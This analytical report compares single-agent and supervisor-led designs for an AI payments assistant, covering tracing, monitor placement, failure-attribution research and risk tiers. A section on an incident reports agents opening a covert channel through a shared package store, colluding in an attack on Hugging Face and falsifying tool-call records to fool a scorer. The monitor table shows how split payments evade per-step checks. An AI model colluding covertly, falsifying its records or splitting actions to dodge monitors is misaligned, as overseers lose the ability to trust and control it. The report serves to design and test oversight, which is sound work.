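A supervisor is most likely to filter an error that starts at one specialist, because the error has to get past the supervisor to reach anyone else. How well this works depends on what the supervisor can compare the specialist's report with. If Design B's supervisor receives only the mail specialist's figure of $4,200, it has nothing to check that figure against. Asking the same specialist again may produce the same mistake. If the records specialist also returns a purchase order for $3,200, the supervisor can detect the conflict and stop the payment.

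A supervisor broadcasts an error when its own instructions or reasoning are wrong, or when it accepts a specialist's mistake and repeats it in an order. The specialists usually have no other source of information, so they have little reason to doubt what the supervisor tells them. Adding specialists does not help if they all get their information from the supervisor. In Xie and colleagues' tests, even reviewers adopted the error when it came from the supervisor.

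In the accounts-payable office, the check is therefore best placed outside the supervisor. The purchase-order check in the payments software would catch the wrong sum whether the mail specialist misread the invoice or the supervisor miscopied the report. Sending a structured copy of the mail specialist's report straight to the payments software would catch only the supervisor's mistake, because the copy would repeat any misreading of the invoice. Where there is no purchase order, a second agent could read the original invoice without seeing the first agent's answer, though two copies of the same model might misread it in the same way.

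The same check would work in Design A. Its agent can also misread an invoice, and no other agent will review the result, but the email stays in its history and the agent can reread it before paying. To compare the two designs, the office could replace $3,200 with $4,200 in the mail tool's output, then count how often each design pays the wrong sum. It should not compare infection rates, since a single agent is always 0% or 100% infected. The office should also plant errors in the supervisor's orders, because that risk exists only in Design B.

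## Recording and monitoring what the agents do

If Design B pays $4,200 on a $3,200 invoice, the office will want to know whether the mail specialist misread the email or the supervisor miscopied the specialist's report. The office can find out only if it saved what each agent received and wrote.

### What a usable record contains

Each item below answers a question that an investigator is likely to ask:

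| What to record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Each model's full input | Had the model that chose the payment read the hidden instruction? |
| Each model's full output | Did the mail specialist report $3,200 or $4,200? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the payments software receive, and what did it do? |
| Sender and recipient of each message | Which agent ordered the payment? |
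| Parent step (the step that started this one) | Which of the day's 300 invoices did this order belong to? |
| Origin of each value | Did the account number come from the vendor records or the email? |
| Credential used | Did the payments specialist pay, or did another agent use its access? |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tool descriptions | Did last week's change to the instructions cause the error? |
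| Time of each step | Did the approval come before the payment? |

Design A needs most of these items too, but it can omit senders and parent steps while it handles one invoice at a time, because a single agent takes every step in order. The origin of a value is the hardest item to record in either design, because models rewrite what they read. CaMeL's interpreter tracks origins, but an ordinary agent does not, so an investigator would have to match the text by hand.

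### One payment as a trace

In Design A, the shortest possible trace of the payment has eight spans. One covers the whole run, and the other seven are:

1. The model reads the clerk's request and chooses the mail tool.
2. The mail tool returns the email.
3. The model chooses the records tool.
4. The records tool returns the supplier's details.
5. The model chooses the payments tool, with a payee, a sum and a date.
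6. The payments software checks its two rules and schedules the payment.
7. The model writes its report to the clerk.

In Design B, the trace branches:

- **Supervisor's run**
  - The supervisor's model orders the mail specialist to find the invoices.
  - **Mail specialist's run:** model call, mail tool, model call.
  - The supervisor's model asks the records specialist for the bank details.
  - **Records specialist's run:** model call, records tool, model call.
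  - The supervisor's model orders the payment.
  - **Payments specialist's run:** model call, payments tool, model call.
  - The supervisor's model answers the clerk.

The four runs, ten model calls and three tool calls make 17 spans. If the office also records the sending and receipt of each of the six messages, the total is 29.

To find where a wrong sum came from, an investigator works backwards from the payments tool to the email. In Design A, this means following two links, from the tool to the model call that chose the sum, and from that call to the email. Design B has four links, from the tool to the payments specialist, then to the supervisor, the mail specialist and the email. If the mail specialist's output and the supervisor's input are both missing, the investigator cannot tell whether the mail specialist or the supervisor introduced the error.

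### How tracing links the steps

*Distributed tracing* follows one request through several programs. Every span carries an identifier for the whole trace, one for itself and one for its parent. When the supervisor calls a specialist, the software sends the trace and span identifiers with the message, and the specialist's software copies them into its own spans. If any program along the way drops them, the specialist's work looks like a run unconnected to the clerk's request.

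OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting this kind of data, and many monitoring products can read it. Its conventions for AI systems give standard names to common steps, such as "invoke_agent" for a run, "chat" for a model call and "execute_tool" for a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the model it uses and the data source it draws on. But for an agent's run, only the type of operation and the model's provider are always required. The office would have to add its own fields for credentials and the origin of each value.

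The default settings also leave out the most useful evidence. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that instrumented programs do not record prompts or tool arguments unless someone turns this on, because they can contain sensitive data. With the defaults, Design B's trace would show when the payments specialist called the payments tool and how many tokens the model used, but not the payee or the sum.

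The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. An earlier scheme recorded each message as a separate event, producing so many that people found them painful to search. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells a gateway for model traffic, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that as of August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release there. Wang sensibly recommends using the standard now, but keeping to a fixed version and testing which fields the system produces.

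Wang also warns that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. It would miss tools that run inside the agent's own program and any model call that takes another route. An office that buys a gateway for Design B therefore still needs to instrument the agents.

### A tool that traces and disrupts a team

Builders can add tracing to an existing team of agents without rewriting it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps the team and records each phase, agent step, message, tool call and model call as an OpenTelemetry span. A message's span contains the sender, the recipient, a short preview and a hash, which is a code computed from the text. If the hash differs between sending and receipt, something changed the message on the way. The message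 cannot be recovered from its hash, so an investigator would also need the full message records, which are optional.

The tool can also disrupt a run at the same points, for example by delaying, dropping or shortening a message. It marks the disrupted span and keeps the structure of the trace, so a user can compare the run with a normal one. The tool would suit the planted-error experiments described earlier, although the office would have to add a fault that swaps one sum for another.

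Seyedghorban and colleagues tested one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. The table gives the extra running time for each second of delay:

| System | Delayed step | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with two agents | Model call | 1.05 s | 1.04 s |
| Demonstration with two agents | Message | 1.30 s | 1.39 s |
| ChatDev, a larger software team | Model call | 48.1 s | 13.9 s |
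| ChatDev, a larger software team | Message | 59.2 s | 6.6 s |

Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small delay can cascade through a larger team. I doubt that the ChatDev results show this. A one-second pause does not change what any message says, so I see little reason for it to cause almost a minute of extra work. ChatDev's runs probably vary a lot in length even without a delay, and the large gaps between the means and medians suggest that a few very long runs dominate the means. Delaying a message also looks worse than delaying a model call when the means are compared, but better when the medians are compared.

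The tests covered only delays. The tool does not yet compare runs or suggest causes, so a person still has to read the evidence it produces.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there is no record of the agents' work, for example when someone has pasted their answer into an email and the logs are gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to identify which agent wrote each part of such a text. Each agent gets a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words its model chooses. A reader would not notice, but an auditor with all the keys can slide a 64-token window along the text, score it against each key, and look for places where the best-matching key changes.

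This method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent in systems of four to six agents arranged in a star, chain or tree. Two existing watermarking methods assigned 74% to 84% correctly, and language models that only read the text assigned at most about a third correctly. The marks had no significant effect on accuracy in maths tests. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders barely changed attribution accuracy, but translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by about five percentage points.

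Recovering the agents' names also helped identify which agent caused a failure. When Nian and colleagues removed the names from records of failed runs, existing methods identified the responsible agent at most 4% of the time. With the recovered names, the methods identified it between 22% and 24% of the time.

The method needs cooperative agents and control over how each model picks its words, which a company that rents a model from a provider may not have. Nian and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge the marks. A more basic problem for Design B is that the supervisor writes the whole answer to the clerk. Even a perfect result would attribute every word to the supervisor, so an auditor could not use it to find which specialist supplied the wrong sum.

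### What recording and screening cost

Suppose a large firm runs the assistant 10,000 times a day. At the average turn counts from Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, it would have to store and screen

10,000 × 7.2 = 72,000 turns a day with one agent

10,000 × 27.7 = 277,000 turns a day with a centralized team

The number of messages rises closely with the extra turns (Kim and colleagues found a correlation above 0.92), so the firm would also have many more messages to check. The gap is smaller for the simple payment traced above, which takes four model calls in Design A and ten in Design B, or 40,000 and 100,000 a day.

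False alarms grow with the number of turns. If a monitor wrongly flags one turn in 1,000 and a person needs five minutes to clear each alarm, the benchmark averages imply 72 false alarms and six hours of work a day for a single agent, compared with 277 alarms and about 23 hours for the team.

Storage depends on how the firm saves each model's input. A model receives its whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens, saving the full input every time over k turns takes

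m + 2m + … + km = mk(k + 1)/2

tokens. For one agent with seven turns this is 28m, and for four agents with seven turns each it is 112m. Saving only the new text at each turn takes 7m and 28m, a quarter as much in both cases. The saving is safe only if the history never shrinks. If the software summarizes or shortens a long history, the record must include the shortened version, because that is what the model read.

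A monitor that must approve each turn before the run continues delays the run. At one second per check, it would add about 7 seconds to an average single-agent run and up to 28 seconds to a team's. The team's delay would be shorter if its specialists worked in parallel.

**Privacy.** The supplier's bank details appear in two model inputs in Design A, both in the same agent's history. In Design B they appear in five, spread over the histories of the records specialist, the supervisor and the payments specialist. Anyone who keeps full traces has to protect all these copies. Wang advises deciding four things before turning on content capture: what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

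A supervisor-and-specialist system may give each specialist access to only one kind of data, but its full trace combines emails, vendor records and payments in one place. An attacker who gets into the trace store can read all the data that the builder kept separate. The agents should not have access to the trace store, and the builder should remove any passwords or keys from the trace before storing it. The trace should identify which credential an agent used without containing the credential.

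### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can watch each agent, each message or the whole run. It might be a set of rules or another language model.

| Position | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | A specialist using a tool in an unusual way | A harmful task divided into ordinary-looking parts |
| Each message | A suspicious order or report | Text that an agent read but did not pass on, and parts that are harmful only together |
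| Whole run | A harmful sequence of ordinary steps | A scheme spread over several runs |

A monitor on the payments specialist that checked each of the dishonest clerk's four $4,900 payments separately would flag none of them. A monitor that covered the whole run could connect the payments to the clerk's request for $19,600. If the clerk made four separate requests on four days, the second monitor would also miss the pattern, and the firm would need a weekly limit for each payee.

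The Cloud Security Alliance similarly argues that a monitor has to judge the full chain of tool calls to detect an intrusion by an agent, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server can each look ordinary.

The main weakness of checking a finished run is that the payment has already been made. A reasonable compromise is to check the run so far just before each payment. With one payment per run, this takes 10,000 checks a day instead of 277,000, although each check covers more text. In Design B, this approach works only if the monitor can read all four histories.

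A monitor that uses a language model also reads the supplier's email, so it belongs in the inventory of components an attacker can reach. It should be able to stop a payment but not make or change one.

### A channel that nobody designed

Monitoring covers only the channels that someone thought to monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software through the same package store, and some found that they could leave text there for others to read. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

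OpenAI had some warning, but nobody connected the evidence in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such note to May 12, during training, and reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. The leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not know about the board. Their team rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new board by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27.

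METR's investigators then had to work with incomplete records:

- **Missing times.** The transcripts had no time for each action. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time.
- **False entries.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call, so that it did not match what had really run. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer. METR could not rule out subtler ones.
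- **Volume.** There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used about $400,000 of AI credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

They also tested whether the records were complete by taking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

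This case is weak evidence about how often an accounts-payable assistant would do something similar, because the agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards and an internal research model did most of the damage. The agents also began as separate single agents, so the case isn't evidence against supervisors. The closest equivalent is the office running 300 copies of Design A on 300 invoices. If every copy can edit the notes in the vendor records, the copies can leave text for each other, even if the design diagram shows no link between them.

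The office's inventory should therefore include unintended channels like this one. The office should also keep the payments software's log where the agents can't access it, and compare it with the traces every day. A payment that appears in the log but in no trace means the tracing has a gap or something other than the agents made the payment.

Alerts need to arrive while staff can still limit the harm. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop an attack that lasts for days, but a single false payment could be irreversible by then.

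### Overseeing a team through its summary

A clerk who sees only the supervisor's final answer oversees little of the system's work. In Design B, that answer comes from one of ten model calls. The supervisor bases it on the specialists' final messages, so if the mail specialist misreads something, the supervisor may still report that it paid the invoice correctly.

METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read and summarize transcripts, and found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The summarizing agents also missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

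As with approvals, the clerk should instead see the exact details from the payments software next to the original invoice. The clerk needs this screen in both designs, because Design A's final report has the same weakness: the model that made a mistake also writes the report on the result.

### When separate messages make a decision easier to inspect

A team's messages can also help an investigator. When Design B's supervisor orders a payment, it has to write instructions for the payments specialist. The investigator can compare those instructions with the mail specialist's report, and software can check both if they use fixed fields. In Design A, the model may go straight from a long history to a payment without writing down which part of the history it relied on.

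The advantage is larger for long tasks. An investigator might find four seven-turn histories, each about one subject, easier to follow than a single 28-turn history that mixes emails, records and payments. In discussing its own incident, OpenAI says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. It trains and deploys agents that work together through a purpose-built tool.

However, an order contains only what the supervisor wrote, and the supervisor may have relied on something else in its history. Design A can also get much of the same benefit if the payments tool requires the agent to supply the invoice and purchase order numbers with each payment. Those fields give an investigator a short, checkable statement of what the payment was for, without adding another agent.

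The office can test this on its own traces. It could plant the same wrong sum in 20 runs of each design, give the traces to someone who does not know where the errors are, and time how long that person takes to find each one.

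## Finding which agent caused a failure

Even with a complete trace of a wrong payment, someone still has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step in the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution*.

Suppose Design B pays $4,200 on the $3,200 invoice. Its ten model calls were:

1. The supervisor asks the mail specialist for the invoices due.
2. The mail specialist calls the mail tool, which returns the email.
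3. The mail specialist reports a sum of $4,200.
4. The supervisor asks the records specialist for the supplier's details.
5. The records specialist calls the records tool.
6. The records specialist reports the bank details and a purchase order for $3,200.
7. The supervisor orders a payment of $4,200.
8. The payments specialist schedules the payment.
9. The payments specialist reports success.
10. The supervisor tells the clerk that it has paid the invoice.

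The payment error occurs at step 8, but the payments specialist only followed the supervisor's instruction, which repeated a figure from the mail specialist.

### Three tests of responsibility

The most common test is counterfactual. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged. The root cause is the earliest such step:

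t* = min{t : correcting step t makes the run succeed}

Correcting step 3, 7 or 8 would have saved the payment, so t* = 3 and the mail specialist is responsible. The test works only if "correcting" means fixing an actual mistake, because a more careful request at step 1 might also have saved the run, even though the original request was not wrong.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they treat the missed check as the decisive step. If the office had told the supervisor to compare every sum with the purchase order, the decisive step would be step 7, not step 3.

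In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) choose the earliest step that introduces an error nobody later repairs, which is step 3 again. If a delegated order already contains the error, they attribute the failure to the order and hold the agent that carries it out responsible only for its own errors.

The right answer for the same run can therefore differ between benchmarks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible attributions and that a method should try to find them all. This seems right for the office, which would want to fix both the misreported sum and the missed check.

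Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer service runs by single agents. Only 66 (11%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. A failure may also have a cause other than the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason.

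### How the methods search a trace

Most methods use a language model as a judge. The three basic ones come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark called Who&When:

- **Whole trace at once.** The judge reads the full record and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the record in order and stops at the first step that it thinks is the decisive mistake.
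- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains.

Binary search is fragile because one wrong choice permanently rules out the right answer. Searching a 10-step run takes up to four choices. If each choice is right 80% of the time (an invented figure), a search that needs all four succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A 156-step run takes up to eight choices, and a search that needs all eight succeeds about 17% of the time.

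Newer methods replay the run to test a suspect. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore the exact state before a chosen step, substitute a corrected action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. If the office got five correct payments out of five after correcting step 3, but only one out of five with the original report, the repair would score 100% − 20% = 80 percentage points. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs by single agents handling refunds, recalls and stock. The best result was 51.3 points, and there were five runs that no model could repair. None of the differences between models remained statistically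 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Another approach is to draw a graph of which steps influenced which. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to build the graph and another to search it. The first agent groups the steps into nodes and records what each node received and produced. It links two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A critic then checks the graph against the log. The second agent starts at a suspicious node and works backwards, and it blames an earlier node only if the error already appears there in the log. Unlike this graph, the lineage graph described earlier is used to check claims while a team is still working.

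### The failed payment, worked two ways

Going step by step, the judge finds nothing wrong with steps 1 and 2. At step 3, it needs to compare the reported $4,200 with the email. If the trace includes the email, the judge can find the mismatch and correctly name the mail specialist. If the trace contains only what the agents wrote, $4,200 looks correct. Nothing then looks wrong until the purchase order for $3,200 at step 6, and the judge may blame the records specialist, which made no mistake.

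The **influence graph** search starts at the payment in step 8. A link leads back to the supervisor's order in step 7, because the payments specialist reused its sum, and a second link leads from that order to the mail specialist's report in step 3. The email itself says $3,200, so the error began in the report and the method names step 3. The supervisor did not reuse the sum in the purchase order, so tracing the wrong sum does not identify the supervisor's missed check. If checking was the supervisor's job, that missed check is the decisive step on Chen and colleagues' definition.

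### How well the methods work with a full trace

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The failures came from three systems:

- **Captain-Agent** (85 failures) assembles a new team for each task.
- **Magentic-One** (91 failures) has a supervisor and a fixed set of specialists, so it is the closest to Design B.
- **SWE-Agent** (44 failures) is a single agent that fixes software. The "agents" to blame are its functional parts, such as planning and tool use.

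The two teams worked on general research and web tasks. Three experienced developers labelled the failures independently, then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their initial agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did.

The judge was GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tested it with and without the task's correct answer (or, for software, the test results), and averaged its accuracy over the three systems:

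| Method | Agent, answer given | Step, answer given | Agent, no answer | Step, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
| Agent that browses the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Browsing agent with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

An office investigating a known overpayment would usually have the correct answer, so the first two columns apply. Even with that answer, the best method found the right step only a third of the time.

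Replay raised step accuracy by three percentage points, or about six of the 220 runs, which is weak evidence that it helped. The method tried up to three suspects and checked only the next three steps after each correction, so it did not establish that a correction would have prevented the failure.

Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the trace from the browsing agent. An agent's inputs are everything it received before acting, and the metadata covers the task, the agents' set-up and the system's design.

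| What the judge could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the top and bottom rows as a 76% improvement in step accuracy. That is the relative improvement (0.30 / 0.17 ≈ 1.76), and the absolute difference is 13 percentage points. An office that leaves content capture off, as OpenTelemetry does by default, would have even less information than in the bottom row, because it would also lose the agents' outputs.

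For Magentic-One, the judge found the right step for 52% of the latest failures but only 8% of the earliest, and failures were concentrated in the early steps. This is discouraging for Design B, where a supervisor's bad plan can look reasonable until much later. Across the three systems, planners and supervisors caused 18% to 29% of failures, and agents that dealt with websites, files or code caused around half.

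### From Who&When to the best results of 2026

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built team with a supervisor. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where it went wrong. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, did not solve the problem.

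Much of the progress since then comes from newer models. When Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole raw log, it found the right step in 46.4% of the runs by automatically assembled teams. The influence graph raised this to 55.2%, which is 11 more of the 125 runs. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 67.2% to 71.2%.

Much simpler changes to the log can also help. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%, and the full graph method raised it to 54.0%. The office should try grouping first because it doesn't need a model.

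Bakish and colleagues also report that the graph method came within three steps of the right answer 84% of the time. That is a loose standard, because the runs averaged about ten model calls and a window of three steps on either side covers seven. On the hand-built team, which is closer to Design B, the method found the exact step only 29.3% of the time and the right agent 63.8% of the time.

These are some of the best results of 2026 on different benchmarks:

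| Benchmark | Kind of failure | Method | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic teams | Natural | Influence graph (Bakish and colleagues) | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Natural | ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 35.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural, long runs | RCTA (Zhang and colleagues) | 24.1% |
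| Who&When Pro | Planted | ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 91.4% |

ReCast is a small trained network that reads a language model's internal states. RCTA retrieves suspicious steps from a long log and compares each step with the instructions that led to it.

ReCast's 91.4% accuracy on *Who&When Pro* is an outlier, and an office should not expect similar results. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects one error. Its runs average only 7.5 steps, and Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark. Such training can reward reliance on surface cues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges trained on another benchmark scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers disturbed a surface cue in the text. This does not show that ReCast relies on such cues, but when it was trained on a separate dataset, its accuracy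 on the natural failures in Who&When and TraceElephant was only 27% to 45%.

LongRCA Bench is probably a better guide to long runs, since its 1,140 failures average 156 steps. RCTA identified the right role in 51.1% of them, but always guessing the role most often at fault for each source of tasks would have been right in 40.3%. Two annotators labelling the same run chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step only 40% of the time, so some of the methods' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

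A tool can also score well by always blaming the last step. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time because, when a run had no decisive step, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which comes at or near the end. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Anyone buying an attribution tool should ask how much it improves on a fixed guess.

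### What MAST says about failures between agents

Attribution finds where a run failed, and a taxonomy can then describe how it failed. The best-known taxonomy for agent teams is MAST, from Cemri and colleagues' 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST sorts failures into 14 types based on more than 1,600 traces, and the 2025 paper found that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as individual models' mistakes.

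In Design B, the misreported $4,200 would be an individual mistake. If a specialist found the purchase order but left it out of its final message, that would be a coordination failure. If nobody had told the supervisor to compare the two sums, that would be a design failure. A better model might prevent the individual mistake but would not necessarily prevent the other two.

MAST's counts are good evidence that failures between agents are common enough to test for. But the traces all come from teams, so the counts can't establish that teams fail more often than single agents. A badly designed task can also make a single agent fail. The frequency of a failure type doesn't measure how much damage it does, so the office should weigh its own failures by the damage they do.

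### Are teams harder to diagnose than single agents?

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, asserts that failures are harder to trace in multi-agent systems because errors spread between agents, which obscures where they started. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here compares fault-finding in single-agent and multi-agent runs of the same task.

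TraceElephant comes closest to comparing single agents with teams, and the gap is small. When given the correct answer, the browsing agent found the right step in 29.6% of failures by SWE-Agent, a single agent, compared with 30.6% for Captain-Agent and 30.8% for Magentic-One, which are both teams. But SWE-Agent was fixing software while the teams did research, so the different tasks could have hidden a difference between the designs.

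Results on Who&When Pro, which includes both single-agent and multi-agent runs, hint instead that failures are easier to trace in single-agent runs. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, left out the single-agent runs because methods already score close to the maximum on them. Those high scores may also reflect easier tasks or more obvious errors.

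The best argument for the inference is run length. Kim and colleagues' centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as single agents, which leaves more steps to search. In LongRCA Bench, all six methods were less accurate on longer runs than on the shortest ones, although the decline was uneven and the tasks also differed. With a team, investigators must also identify which agent caused the failure, a step that Design A never requires.

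The office could test this directly by giving a judge the traces from the planted-error test described earlier.

### Using attribution in an incident review

A method that identifies the right agent about 66% of the time and the right step about 30% of the time is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but not to establish which agent was at fault. If the office rewrote a specialist's instructions after every diagnosis, it would change the wrong agent about a third of the time.

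A better procedure is to ask the judge for several suspects, check each one against the inputs in the trace, and replay the most likely. The replay has to use a copy of the payments software, so that no money moves, and it should include the placebo. If correcting either step 3 or step 7 saves the payment, the review should record both. If no correction helps, the cause may be the design of the system or something outside it.

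### Using attribution for an automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown has a harder job, because it must act before anyone knows that the run has failed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily runs go wrong, and a monitor catches 60 of them while flagging 10% of the good runs, the rate that Naagarajan and Streif allow in their main results. The share of alarms that are real is then

60 / (60 + 990) ≈ 5.7%

Stopping every flagged run would interrupt 990 good ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, which is sensible when failures are this rare.

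A model that is good at explaining failures may still be poor at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models monitor runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the model could let the action proceed or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of the five as a live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. An office should therefore test a live monitor on decisions it makes during a run.

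The purchase-order check can stop a payment without anyone knowing which agent is at fault. Suspending only the agent that a judge identifies would be riskier, because a wrong diagnosis would leave the faulty agent running.

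## Matching the design to the level of risk

Full traces, paired tests and human approvals cost money, and an assistant that only drafts emails needs fewer of these safeguards than one that sends payments to strangers. Sorting jobs into risk tiers helps an office decide how many safeguards each job needs and whether the extra exposure of a supervisor-and-specialist system is acceptable.

### Five questions that set the tier

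The office should answer these questions separately for each job it gives the assistant:

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much could the firm lose before someone stopped it? | Under $500 | $500 to $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| Can the firm undo the action? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Partly, or with someone else's help | No |
| Whose text does the agent read? | Only staff's | Known outsiders' | Anyone's |
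| What can the agent do by itself? | Prepare work for a person to carry out | Act within limits enforced in code | Act without such limits |
| How many people could one failure harm? | One or two | Up to about 50 | More than 50 |

The job has one tier for loss and one for people harmed, and it starts in the higher of the two. It moves up one tier if the firm cannot undo the action, and up one if the answers on outside text and autonomy are both "high". The office should answer as if there were no human approvals, because the tier will determine which approvals the job needs.

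Most of these questions come from official guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, lists tolerance for error, reversibility, exposure to external systems and autonomy among its risk factors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The question about people, the dollar bands and the rule for combining the answers are judgements. A firm should set its own bands based on what it can afford to lose.

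IMDA describes a similar approach already in use at Dayos, a company that sells automation software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the lowest tier (60% of requests, such as password resets) without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of its work. In the middle tier (30%), an engineer must approve each fix. The agent does not handle the top tier (10%), which includes security changes. The example includes no error rates, so it is evidence that using tiers is practical, but not that these tiers are safe.

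### What each tier requires

The table gives a default design for each tier and the minimum safeguards. The last column separates judgements from recommendations in official guidance.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default design** | One agent with a short list of tools | One agent with limits in code, and a new copy for each item | The agent that reads outside text cannot take the risky action | Judgement, though the Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating functions |
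| **Evidence needed to depart from it** | Better results on the office's own tasks | Better results, a paired safety test, and a net benefit on pessimistic figures | Evidence that no single misled agent could cause a loss the firm cannot afford | Judgement |
| **Records** | Tool calls and final outputs | All model inputs and outputs, credentials and versions | The same, plus the origin of each value | Judgement, except that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping agents from writing to logs |
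| **Tests** | 50 past cases and some doctored emails | About 220 tasks for each design compared | The same, plus tests in which each agent in turn is hostile | Judgement on numbers; IMDA recommends testing agents both singly and together |
| **Approvals** | Spot checks | A person approves large or unusual actions | One person approves every action and a second checks it | IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions; the second person is a judgement |

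These defaults are more permissive than some official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this strictly would let the assistant draft emails but not pay anyone. IMDA is less strict, and its examples include an agent that runs a company's payroll. Letting an agent make capped payments to known suppliers seems reasonable if ordinary software enforces the cap, but a cautious firm could fairly disagree.

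The table also leaves out the agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But reviewer agents did not reliably stop a planted error in Xie and colleagues' tests, and a purchase-order check in software is cheaper and harder to mislead.

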